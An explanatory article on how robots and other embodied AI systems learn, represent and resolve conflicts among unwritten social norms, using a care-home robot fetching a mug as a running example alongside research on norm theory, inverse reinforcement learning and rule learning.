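# How robots and other embodied AI learn unwritten social norms and repair breaches of them

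## What unwritten norms are and why robots break them

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation, which people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. Examples include queuing and leaving a colleague's lunch alone in the office fridge. A sanction is any response that marks behaviour as unacceptable, from a frown to exclusion from the group. Most adults follow many norms every day but would struggle to list them. Engineers who build embodied agents (AI systems that perceive and act in a physical space or a simulation of one) have to get the same norms into machines that did not grow up among people.

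Suppose a resident of a care home asks a robot to fetch a mug. The shortest path is 5 metres and runs between two other residents who are talking, while a detour around them is 8 metres. The nearest mug has someone's name on it. The request mentioned none of this. If the robot takes the shortest path and brings back the named mug, it does what the resident literally asked but breaks two unwritten norms that almost any human visitor would have followed.

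### What makes a rule a social norm

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on the condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may sanction those who don't. On this account, a visitor walks around the two people talking because she believes that others walk around and that they would think badly of someone who barged through. If she stopped believing either thing, she might well take the shorter path between them. How many people count as "enough" varies with the norm and the person, so each person's preference depends on whether she believes her own threshold has been reached.

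The conditional part separates norms from several similar things. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri does not count brushing one's teeth in the morning as a norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Moral rules also hold regardless of what others do, so harming a prisoner is inexcusable even if everyone else did it. With a norm such as paying club dues, "nobody else pays" is a passable excuse. A law comes from the state, which writes it down, specifies whom it binds and attaches formal penalties. Norms also differ from personal opinions, since someone can dislike a norm and still follow it for years. When private belief and normative expectation conflict, Bicchieri predicts that people will follow the expectation.

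Conventions are the rules most similar to social norms. Driving on the left needs only the empirical expectation, because once everyone else does it, nobody gains by doing otherwise. A social norm typically exists where a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. Bicchieri shows the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle of game theory. Suppose two residents share a kitchen and each can wash up or leave the mess. The table ranks the outcomes for each resident from best to worst, first without a norm of washing up and then with one.

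| Choices | Without the norm (first resident, second resident) | With the norm (first resident, second resident) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wash up | second best, second best | best, best |
| First washes up, second leaves it | worst, best | worst, third |
| First leaves it, second washes up | best, worst | third, worst |
| Both leave it | third, third | second best, second best |

Without the norm, each resident does better by leaving the mess, whatever the other does, so both leave it and get their third choice. With the norm, someone who leaves the mess while the other washes up faces disapproval, which lowers that outcome from their first choice to their third. Each resident now does better by washing up if the other does, but still does better by leaving the mess if the other leaves it. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both follow the norm or neither does.

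A robot whose software accounts only for distance and time is still playing the first game. A frown can change a visitor's choice, but it won't change the robot's unless someone has programmed the robot to take frowns into account.

Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions rather than social norms. In a large group, she counts a rule as a convention if one person can break it without perceptibly hurting anyone else. Shaking hands is a convention by that test, because someone who bows instead hurts nobody. Walking between two people who are talking does hurt them, so it looks more like a breach of a social norm. The distinction matters less for a robot, which starts with neither kind of expectation.

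Social psychologists make a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what people in a situation usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what they think one ought to do. The two can conflict. Care staff in a hurry, for example, might cut between residents all day while agreeing that one shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an experiment that tested which kind of norm has more influence. Bicchieri and Xiao used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They told some players what earlier players had done, others what earlier players said one ought to do, and others both. Either kind of message changed what players did so long as the messages did not conflict. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about what others had done had an effect.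 Dividing money in a game is very different from moving through a corridor, but the result is a problem for anyone who wants a robot to learn by copying, because the robot would learn the descriptive norm when residents may well expect it to follow the injunctive one.

Asking people what they think also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Bicchieri's account of norms with a rival one by Geoffrey Brennan and three colleagues. On the Brennan account, a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group actually has the matching attitude and a significant proportion knows this. Bicchieri requires only that people believe the others have it. The accounts differ on what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where nearly everyone privately dislikes a rule, assumes the rest endorse it, and complies. Bicchieri counts such a rule as a norm, but it seems to fail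 Brennan's first condition. A robot that surveyed the residents in private and a robot that watched them in the lounge could therefore learn opposite rules.

Physical distance is the classic case of a norm that people follow without stating it. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the American anthropologist Edward Hall described four zones around a person: intimate distance out to about 45 centimetres, personal distance to about 1.2 metres, social distance to about 3.6 metres, and public distance beyond that. He drew the figures mainly from middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States and expected other cultures to differ. Few people could quote these figures, yet most step back when a stranger comes too close. If the two residents in the care home sit 1.5 metres apart, a robot half a metre wide that drives down the middle passes 50 centimetres from each, just outside the intimate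 zone that people keep for those closest to them.

### Why the instructions leave them out

Unwritten norms may be too numerous to write down. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle speculates that people know more social and moral norms than they know words in their native language. He suggests picking ten random words from a dictionary and seeing how many norms each brings to mind. "Mug" alone brings to mind norms about whose it is, how full to fill it, which end to offer, where to set it down and who washes it.

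Malle also argues that a robot with one job in one place needs only the norms of that place, which reduces the number it must learn. An elder-care robot, for example, does not need the norms of a kindergarten. The remaining norms are no simpler, though, because the context keeps changing even within one building. A mug with a name on it is the right one to bring if the name is that of the resident who asked. A robot that normally goes around people who are talking should go straight between them if someone has fallen at the far end of the room. People easily recognize when one norm overrides another, and Malle notes that cues in a setting seem to bring the right norms to mind without conscious effort.

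The ease with which people follow norms makes the norms hard to write down. Bicchieri describes them as default rules that people follow automatically when a situation triggers them, becoming aware of the beliefs behind a rule only when something violates it. A care-home manager drafting instructions for the robot therefore cannot simply list the norms from memory, though she will remember the ones that someone broke recently.

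Prohibitions are even harder to learn by watching, because obeying them produces no visible behaviour. Bicchieri's examples are "do not stare at someone you pass by" and the rule against touching people one is not intimate with while talking to them. Nobody codifies these rules, and newcomers to a country learn them by trial and error. An observer who never sees the behaviour cannot tell whether a rule forbids it or people simply don't want to do it. A hundred recordings of staff fetching mugs might contain no case of someone taking a named mug without asking. They would also contain no one fetching a mug while walking backwards, and an observer could not tell from the recordings which of the two would upset the residents.

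### What a robot has in place of norms

A robot's behaviour comes from its policy, the rule that takes what the robot currently perceives and returns its next action. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but more often they train one, and one common way of training needs a reward function: a formula that scores outcomes or actions, which the agent tries to maximise. The measurable properties that go into such a formula are its features. For the errand, a simple reward function with two features might be:

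reward = 10 × (mug delivered) − 1 × (metres travelled)

If the lengths cover the whole trip, the path through the conversation scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour scores 10 − 8 = 2. A policy that maximises this reward cuts between the residents every time. The robot is working correctly, but the formula has no term for what the residents mind.

An engineer could add a third feature, the number of conversations the robot crosses, with a penalty *w* for each. The short path now scores 5 − *w*, and the detour wins whenever *w* is greater than 3. The engineer might set *w* to 4, which treats one interruption as equal to four metres of travel. But if somebody moves a sofa and the detour grows to 10 metres, the short path scores 1 and the detour 0, so the robot crosses the conversation again. The engineer has to pick a number for something people have never quantified, and then do the same for named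 mugs, closed doors and sleeping residents.

The penalty also has no effect unless the robot can detect a conversation, and no choice of weights will make up for a missing feature. To a camera, two people talking can look much like two people silently watching television.

Much of the work on teaching robots norms tries to avoid writing such formulas by hand. In one approach, the robot learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone performing a task. Another approach uses a vision-language model, which developers train on images and text so that it can describe scenes and propose actions. Given a camera image of the lounge, the model may describe two people talking and a mug with a name on it, although nobody programmed it to recognize either. Even if that description is correct, it doesn't determine what the robot should do.

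### Why people apply social rules to machines

All this would matter little if residents thought of the robot as a kind of trolley, which can get in the way but can't be rude. The main evidence that people judge machines socially began with experiments at Stanford University in the 1990s, under the slogan "computers are social actors". *Computers Are Social Actors*, an early talk by Nass (1992), reported that computer-literate people judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". *The Media Equation*, by Reeves and Nass, went on to argue that people treat media in general as they treat real people and places. It also reported that a large face on a screen can invade a viewer's body space, a finding that recalls Hall.

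The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant some facts, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on that same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.5, much as people are kinder about a teacher when speaking to the teacher directly. The researchers took this as a sign of an automatic response that experience with computers would not weaken.

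In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) closely repeated the study with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. She suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once it becomes ordinary. That may be right, but the original comparison had only about ten people in each group, and one failed replication isn't enough to tell whether the effect faded or was always weak. Heyselaar adds that participants today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines.

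Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) revise the theory in *Building a Stronger CASA*. They argue that people still respond to machines automatically, but that after decades of living with talking devices, they do so using separate scripts developed for machines. They also restate that people respond socially only if the machine gives enough social cues and seems to be the source of what it communicates, not just a channel for somebody else. A robot that rolls up to a resident and answers her seems to meet both conditions more easily than a desktop computer did in 1994. It also comes back every day, whereas the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes.

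Recent experiments fit the idea of separate scripts fairly well. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, found that people were less generous in a network when they knew it included bots, and did not think bots deserved help the way humans do. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a study with 1,152 participants, found that people cooperated with AI agents that had a fair persona as much as they did with other people, but not with selfish or unconditionally cooperative agents to the same degree. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people apply different norms to a language model acting on someone's behalf than to a human in the same role. They think that when the decision is the model's alone, it should be neither ungenerous nor too generous.

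These games involved money and favours, and no robot was present. Still, they make it risky to assume that the same rules apply to robots and people. The two residents might want the robot to keep farther away than they would want a nurse to, or they might pay it no more attention than a vacuum cleaner. Watching how nurses walk through the lounge would not show which is true.

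## How a norm is represented inside a machine

A robot that has learned to leave other people's mugs alone must store that norm in some form. It can store an explicit rule with a context attached, such as "in the lounge, taking a mug with someone else's name on it is forbidden." It can also store a norm implicitly as a penalty, such as 4 points subtracted in a reward function each time the robot passes between people who are talking. The penalty can also lie in the weights of a neural network, where no single number represents mugs or names. Robots with explicit and implicit norms may behave identically in ordinary situations, but they differ when a resident asks for a reason or when two norms conflict.

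### Explicit rules and implicit costs

A care-home manager can read an explicit rule, delete it if it is wrong, and add another in one sentence. The robot can also cite the rule when someone asks why it came back without a mug. Scheutz and Little argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with only a reward function cannot give this kind of explanation. It picks the action with the best total score, so it has no way to represent that it broke one norm to keep another. This claim is slightly too strong for a formula with labelled penalties, because an engineer could read off which ones applied, but it is much more convincing for a neural network.

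The first argument for implicit costs is that explicit rules need a vocabulary. Nobody can write the rule about mugs until the robot has concepts for "mug", "name" and "lounge", and some norms have no convenient words. A cost can rise smoothly as the robot gets closer to two people talking, and a network might pick up cues from their posture that no engineer thought to list. Human values also change, which is another reason many researchers prefer to infer them from behaviour.

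Large language models learn norms from text and hold them implicitly. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can use norms to work out what a speaker means. When someone serving drinks asks for "the mug", a clean one is the sensible choice, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. Even the strongest models tested were inconsistent, sometimes across nearly identical scenes, and did worst when norms were unstated or in conflict. Newer models may do better. The expected answers were also somewhat uncertain, since in the scenes the researchers kept, between 31% and 65% of people's answers, depending on the norm, picked only the expected object.

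Reward functions can also fail when a norm depends on past events. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a care robot whose patient occasionally gave or withdrew consent. The robot was supposed to provide care only if the most recent signal was consent. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, to demonstrations that followed this norm perfectly. In all 500 trials, the resulting robot chose wrongly on 30% to 70% of steps, about as well as chance. Its reward depended only on the current moment, and most moments contained no signal.

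Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers could add "patient currently consents" to what the robot keeps track of only if they knew in advance which past events matter, and knowing that is close to knowing the norm already. They grant that a neural network with memory might solve the problem, though it would be somewhat harder to interpret. Their own method searches for a logical rule that fits the behaviour, and it can express the consent norm. But someone has to supply the basic concepts, and Kasenberg and colleagues expected the search to take a long time.

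Scheutz and Little made a more direct comparison in 2025, using a simulated supermarket. Their explicit learner watches other agents shop. If every demonstrator takes the same action at a location, the learner records that action as obligatory. If demonstrators differ, it records each of their actions as permitted. It treats anything it has not seen as forbidden. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it had recorded an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 locations where it had to choose a move. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of its own practice.

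An agent learning by trial and error, losing 50 points per violation, needed about 1,500 practice rounds to become reliable. On the full shopping task, such an agent could commit more than 50 violations in one early round. Inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours to recover a reward function for the basket task alone.

The explicit learner had a considerable advantage, though, because its demonstrations came from the trial-and-error agent after that agent had finished training. It also inferred from two complete shopping trips that shoppers are obliged to take a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm, but putting food in the basket is just what people come to do. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action recorded as obligatory may only be the most efficient one. The learner has turned a descriptive norm into an injunctive one, and writing the result in logic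 doesn't correct the mistake.

Engineers can also combine the two options. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, uses a reward function for an agent's mission and keeps the agent's obligations separate.

### A rule with a degree of confidence

A robot that learns from people will rarely be certain of a rule. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle) therefore represents each norm in four parts: a context, such as a library; a deontic operator, which marks something as obligatory, permitted or forbidden; the action or state the operator applies to; and an interval between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the evidence supports the norm. In the paper's example, the norm forbidding yelling in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], while the norm forbidding talking there has [0.3, 0.6].

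The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. A source distributes one unit of weight, called mass, among the possible answers and can leave some uncommitted. The lower end of the interval, called belief, is the mass that directly supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the mass against it. An even split among people with plenty of evidence gives something close to [0.5, 0.5], and no evidence gives [0, 1], whereas an ordinary probability could be 0.5 in both cases.

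Suppose the care-home robot wants to know whether it may enter a bedroom when the door is ajar. One source gives mass 0.6 to "permitted", 0.1 to "forbidden" and 0.3 to "unknown". Belief in "permitted" is 0.6 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the interval is [0.6, 0.9]. A second source gives 0.5 to "permitted" and 0.5 to "unknown". Dempster's rule of combination multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other:

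| | Second source: permitted (0.5) | Second source: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First source: permitted (0.6) | permitted, 0.30 | permitted, 0.30 |
| First source: forbidden (0.1) | contradiction, 0.05 | forbidden, 0.05 |
| First source: unknown (0.3) | permitted, 0.15 | unknown, 0.15 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides everything else by the remaining 0.95. "Permitted" gets 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.79, and "forbidden" gets about 0.05. The combined interval is therefore about [0.79, 0.95], which is higher and narrower than the first source's.

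Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. If two nurses are repeating what the same manager told them, the robot will become too confident. The rule also has a flaw that the computer scientist Taylor Olson, in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), calls dictatorial. A source that puts all its mass on one answer overrides any less certain source that disagrees. If one nurse gives 1.0 to "permitted" and another gives 0.9 to "forbidden", the combined belief in "permitted" is still 1.0. Olson's remedy is to leave a little doubt in every source. If the first nurse's mass drops to 0.95, the interval for "permitted" falls to about [0.66, 0.69].

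Sarathy and colleagues instead use a weighted average in their learning algorithm. With equal weights, the two sources in the table would give [0.55, 0.95], so the second source slightly lowers the belief even though it supports the same conclusion. Averaging gives more cautious estimates, but an engineer has to choose the weights.

One test of the algorithm used people's judgements of what is permitted in pictures of a library and a boardroom. Two simulated agents moved from the library to the boardroom, and only the first always had correct information about which room it was in. Among the people surveyed, 42% thought talking was permitted in the library. The first agent ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for that norm, which contains the survey figure. The second agent, whose location was uncertain near the doorway, counted some boardroom evidence towards the library and ended with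 [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes the survey figure. A narrow interval may therefore only mean that the robot has a lot of evidence, some of it from the wrong room.

### Asking a community for its norms

Malle has also studied how to collect norms. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of everyday places and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" (prescriptions) or "not allowed to do here" (prohibitions). The norms depended heavily on the place, especially the prescriptions. Of the 80 most widely shared prescriptions across eight places, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

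A second group of 100 people then judged whether norms fitted a picture of a place. More than 90% recognised the prescriptions that the first group had produced for that place, while only about half accepted prescriptions produced for other places. People were slower to judge prohibitions and worse at telling which ones fitted, and the first group had also listed fewer of them. A robot that starts with norms collected this way will probably know prescriptions, such as greeting residents, before it knows prohibitions, such as which mugs not to touch. The participants were also judging what people should do, not what robots should do.

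Malle and colleagues would store the results as a starting norm base, in which each norm links a context to an action with a certain deontic force, from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest requirement. They also propose treating efficiency as one more norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3. Engineers could then ask residents how much speed matters compared with politeness, instead of deciding themselves how many metres of travel an interruption is worth. The robot would receive a penalty for violating a norm but no reward for complying, since it could otherwise collect endless rewards just for not crashing into things. They had not yet tested the full system.

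### The robot that learned who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark conveys who owns the mug, an instruction about that particular mug, and a general rule about other people's belongings. The system, which ran on a physical robot at Yale University, stored these separately as probabilities of ownership, permissions for individual objects, and explicit rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any".

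To learn a rule, the robot starts with one that forbids an action on every object, then adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden examples and as few of the allowed ones as possible. It guesses who owns a new object from its position, its colour and who last handled it. It can also use Bayes' rule to infer ownership from a prohibition. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that a block belongs to Alexis, the only person around, and someone forbids it to throw the block away. If its only rule is against throwing away owned objects, the probability rises to 100%. If it also has a rule against throwing away red objects and the block is red, the probability stays at 40%, because the colour already explains the prohibition.

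Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks and three possible owners. The robot had to learn three rules, and they measured how often the learned rules gave the right answer about whether an action was allowed:

| What the robot knew about ownership | Permissions given for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
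| Owners known with 40–80% certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| No learning, everything assumed allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

In a separate test, the robot predicted ownership with about 90% accuracy after learning the owners of half the blocks. When told to throw away everything except what the rules protected, it made about 6 mistakes in 20, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. These are good results from very few examples, but the blocks were clustered by owner, and objects in a shared kitchen may not be.

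A demonstration on the physical robot also exposed a weakness. The robot refused to throw away one person's object when a second person asked, but it complied once the second person claimed to be the object's sole owner.

### Exceptions and conflicts

The Yale robot deals with exceptions by checking its list of individual permissions, so it can handle everything Blake owns except a favourite pencil. But most exceptions depend on circumstances. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) formalizes these by treating an obligation as defeated when another norm permits breaking it under some condition and the agent can infer that the condition holds. For example, a robot that must keep quiet in a bedroom may speak if the resident asks it a question.

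People also change their minds. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), a woman called Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records, and later says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later, narrower permission becomes an exception to the ban. A broad ban cancels an earlier narrow permission, and a narrow ban limits a broad permission whichever comes first. Where two instructions only partly overlap, the ban takes precedence if the agent treats actions as forbidden by default. That default suits private information, but for walking or sitting, Olson and colleagues recommend assuming that actions are permitted.

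These rules are predictable, and the researchers prove that they never mark the same action as both permitted and forbidden. But the result can still differ from what a person meant. If Karli asks the agent to tell her children about her health and later repeats the general ban, the agent will tell them nothing, though she may have meant the ban only for strangers. The system also treats "you must" as "you may", so even before she repeated the ban, it would not have contacted the children on its own initiative.

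Giving priority to the latest instruction makes sense when the instructions come from one person, but it can't settle a clash between unrelated norms. Malle and colleagues settle such clashes by comparing the norms' deontic force, meaning how strongly each one requires or forbids an action. If the norm against passing between people who are talking has a force of 0.5 and the norm to reach a resident who has fallen has a force of 0.95, the robot passes between them to reach the resident. Scheutz and Little describe an earlier method that gives each norm a weight and, when the robot can't satisfy them all, suspends those with the smallest total weight for the shortest possible time. The weights must still be set or learned, as with a reward function, but the robot can name the norm it broke.

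### What is normal and what is right

All these methods can accurately record a bad norm. If every member of staff reads residents' letters, a robot that learns from staff will record this as permitted. Olson argues that a learner should therefore distinguish normative beliefs, which are what a population thinks one ought to do, from normative knowledge, which the learner can derive from basic moral principles.

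The argument borrows from the theory of knowledge. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him, including that the moon is made of cheese. Even if the moon were made of cheese, Joe wouldn't know it, because he would have believed his friends either way. A machine that learns morality only from other people's judgements is in the same position. It may have learned that hurting people is wrong, but with different teachers it would have learned the opposite. It can't check by observation either, because no camera can detect that something is wrong. Olson concludes that the machine needs some moral axioms that its teachers cannot overwrite.

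This assumes that there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes, which many philosophers reject. Someone who rejects that assumption can still accept the practical point, because a care home has good reason to want some rules that a malicious visitor can't talk the robot out of. Olson's division also fits Bicchieri's distinction between social norms and moral rules.

Olson tested the idea in an "Inverted World", where every instruction was reversed, so hitting people was obligatory. Without axioms, the system got all 34 moral questions wrong. With seven axioms, including bans on harm and lying, it got 28 right. It still learned 74 of the 75 inverted conventions, such as eating with one's fingers. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm.

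The test favoured the axioms somewhat. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral matter or a convention, Olson relabelled it to match the axioms. Olson also added 120 facts and 20 rules to the system's background knowledge. All six failures involved the only axiom that required an action, which was to help others. A ban on harm rules out every way of harming someone, but a general duty to help doesn't determine which acts of help it requires. The system therefore had no grounds to reject a teacher's instruction not to help an injured person.

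## Learning norms by watching people

The Yale robot learned whose mug was whose because people told it. Care home staff don't have time to comment on everything a robot does, but a robot there can also learn by watching staff, visitors and residents walk through the lounge, since every trip gives some evidence of what they consider acceptable. It can copy their movements, or it can work out what they were trying to achieve and avoid, and then plan its own movements.

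### Copying the movements

The simplest kind of imitation is behavioural cloning. Engineers record a robot's sensor data and the driver's actions while a person drives it, then train a neural network to predict the driver's next action from the sensor data. Nobody has to name a norm or decide how bad it is to break one. If the drivers go around people who are talking to each other, the network should learn to do so too.

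For *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded people driving robots considerately and trained a network to imitate them. Four people, including two of the researchers, used a joystick to drive a four-legged robot and a wheeled one around the University of Texas at Austin. The network learned to predict the driver's path over the next ten metres and the joystick commands. In a trial with 14 people, a robot had to get past a single person who was either standing in its way or walking towards it. Participants rated the robot 4.4 out of 5 for consideration when it used the trained network, and 2.9 when it used a standard navigation program. This was a weak comparison because the standard program takes no account of people's comfort. The trial also didn't include people in conversation.

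Cloning has two well-known weaknesses. First, the network learns only about situations that the drivers got into. If no driver ever steered the robot into the middle of a conversation by mistake, the network has no example of how to back out. Second, a small error puts the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the network's next prediction is worse, so the errors add up.

The other weakness is that considerate people behave differently from one another. Karnan and colleagues trained a second network to tell two of their drivers apart from ten-second clips of the same route, and it was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their cloning method minimised the squared distance from the driver's path, which favours an average of the drivers' paths. If one driver passes a conversation on the left and another on the right, the average path goes through the middle of the conversation.

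### From behaviour to a penalty

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated paths, rather than averaging them. The robot can then use that function in a room where nobody has given a demonstration. But infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

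Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed what became a standard way of choosing among them, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each path has feature counts, such as metres travelled and conversations crossed, and its reward is the sum of these counts multiplied by their weights. The model then assigns each path a probability:

probability of a path = e^(reward of that path) ÷ Z

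Here e is about 2.72, and Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probability distribution that matches the average feature counts in the demonstrations without adding any other assumptions. The formula also allows for people who usually take the best path but sometimes don't.

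Learning the weights takes repeated small steps. At each step, the computer works out how often each feature would occur if the current weights were right, and adjusts the weight in proportion to the difference:

change in weight ∝ average count observed − average count expected

In the care home, the path through the conversation is 5 metres and the detour is 8 metres. Suppose people take the detour nine times in ten and each metre carries a penalty of 1. The observed average is then 0.1 interruptions per trip. The table shows the model's predictions for different values of *w*, the penalty for interrupting.

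| Penalty *w* | Interruptions expected per trip | Observed minus expected | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | −0.85 | rises quickly |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.40 | rises |
| 4 | 0.27 | −0.17 | rises slowly |
| 5.2 | 0.10 | 0 | stays put |
| 7 | 0.02 | +0.08 | falls |

With only two paths, *w* can also be calculated directly. The detour is e^(−8) ÷ e^(−5−*w*) = e^(*w*−3) times as likely as the short path. Setting this ratio equal to 9 gives *w* = 3 + ln 9, or about 5.2. Of this, 3 offsets the detour's extra metres and 2.2 reflects how consistently people go around. With the engineer's guess of 4, the robot cut through once the moved sofa had lengthened the detour to 10 metres. With 5.2, it would still narrowly favour the detour.

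This calculation assumes that the penalty for each metre is known. If that penalty is *m*, the same observations show only that *w* = 3*m* + 2.2, so *m* = 1 with *w* = 5.2 and *m* = 0.5 with *w* = 3.7 fit equally well. Moving the sofa to lengthen the detour would help distinguish them, because people would then go around 55% of the time under the first pair of values and 77% under the second. A few more days of watching would be enough to tell which pair fits better.

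Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. The model learned weights for 22 features, including road types, speeds and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips not used in training, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for predictions based on the fastest route. Other learning methods scored 75% to 78%. The improvement is modest, but it shows that a computer can recover unwritten preferences if it is given a good list of features.

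### Two explanations for one detour

What the robot learns depends heavily on its list of features. The two residents in the lounge sit 1.5 metres apart, so anyone who crosses their conversation also passes through a narrow gap. People may go around because they dislike narrow gaps. If the robot counts gaps instead of conversations, the same arithmetic gives a penalty of 5.2 for a narrow gap.

If the robot counts both narrow gaps and interruptions, any two penalties that add up to 5.2 fit the data perfectly. The updates for the two features are always equal, so a learner that starts both penalties at zero will end with 2.6 for each. Outside the lounge, these penalties can fail. When two people talk across a wide hallway, there is no narrow gap, and the 2.6 penalty for interrupting them is too small to justify a detour of three extra metres, so the robot drives between them. A robot that had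 put the whole penalty on narrow gaps would also drive between them, and it would make long detours around pairs of empty armchairs.

More recordings of the same lounge won't help. The robot needs cases where only one of the two features is present, such as people walking between empty chairs or around a conversation in an open space. If it only watches, it may wait a long time for these.

### Norms that depend on the context

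The tenth trip may not have been a lapse. Suppose that 90 of 100 trips took place on calm afternoons and all went around the conversation, while the other 10 were made by nurses who cut through it as they hurried to a resident who had fallen. A single penalty of 5.2 fits the total, but it is too low for calm afternoons and too high for emergencies. A robot that maximises this reward will go around the conversation even in an emergency.

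*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents CNIRL, a method that learns a separate reward function for each norm, plus one for the task. A neural network uses the context to give each function an activation score, and the scores add up to 1. The agent can act on the weighted sum of the functions or only on the one with the highest score. CNIRL learns both the rewards and the activation scores from the same demonstrations. In a care home, for example, the score for "don't interrupt" should be high on a calm afternoon and close to zero when someone has fallen.

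An engineer could instead add the context to the robot's description of the world, but the description quickly becomes very large. One test simulated a cocktail party on a grid of 225 squares. With ten guests who each may or may not want a drink, there are 1,024 possible contexts and so 230,400 combinations of context and position. CNIRL keeps the 225 positions and solves one smaller problem for each norm. Its running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while that of three older methods grew exponentially.

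At the party, the agent had to serve guests who wanted something and keep away from the rest. With one guest, all four methods learned to serve whenever they should. In a harder test, a supply car followed a marathon runner who sometimes wanted a break and sometimes wanted to be left alone. With five supply points, CNIRL learned to help and seldom got in the way. Only one older method was still fast enough to run, and it helped less often and could not tell when the runner wanted a break.

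The conditions were favourable because the demonstrators were simulated and followed the norms, and the agent received each guest's wishes as an input. A care-home robot would have to guess those wishes. Guo and colleagues also assume that the agent's actions do not affect the context, but a robot that approaches two people may well end their conversation, and a norm against interrupting would then no longer apply.

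### What nobody does

A penalty is an awkward way to represent a prohibition, because a large enough benefit will always outweigh it. Inverse constrained learning instead infers which actions the demonstrators treated as forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) starts from a known task reward and uses the maximum-entropy formula to predict what people would do if nothing were forbidden. The algorithm forbids the action that was predicted to be most likely among those no demonstrator took, then recalculates and repeats until another prohibition would explain little more about the demonstrations.

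An observer who knows what people want can better tell a forbidden act, such as taking a mug with someone's name on it, from one that people simply have no wish to do, such as walking backwards. Recordings alone can't separate the two. Say that a named mug is 3 metres away, a plain one is 6 metres away, and each metre of walking lowers a mug's value by 1. Without a norm, people should choose the named mug 95% of the time. The chance that three people in a row would walk on to the plain one is less than 1 in 9,000, so if they do, something is probably stopping them from taking the named one. Walking backwards is slow and awkward, so the formula might give it a probability of 0.1%, and it would be no surprise if a hundred recordings didn't show it.

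This inference depends on having the right reward for the task. If people choose the plain mugs because they are bigger, and the reward ignores size, the robot will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. Breaches also cause problems for strict prohibitions. If one hurried nurse takes a named mug, a rule that always forbids it no longer fits all the demonstrations, so the robot must either drop the rule or allow for occasional breaches. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) extends the approach, using the same maximum-entropy formula.

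### What a room reveals

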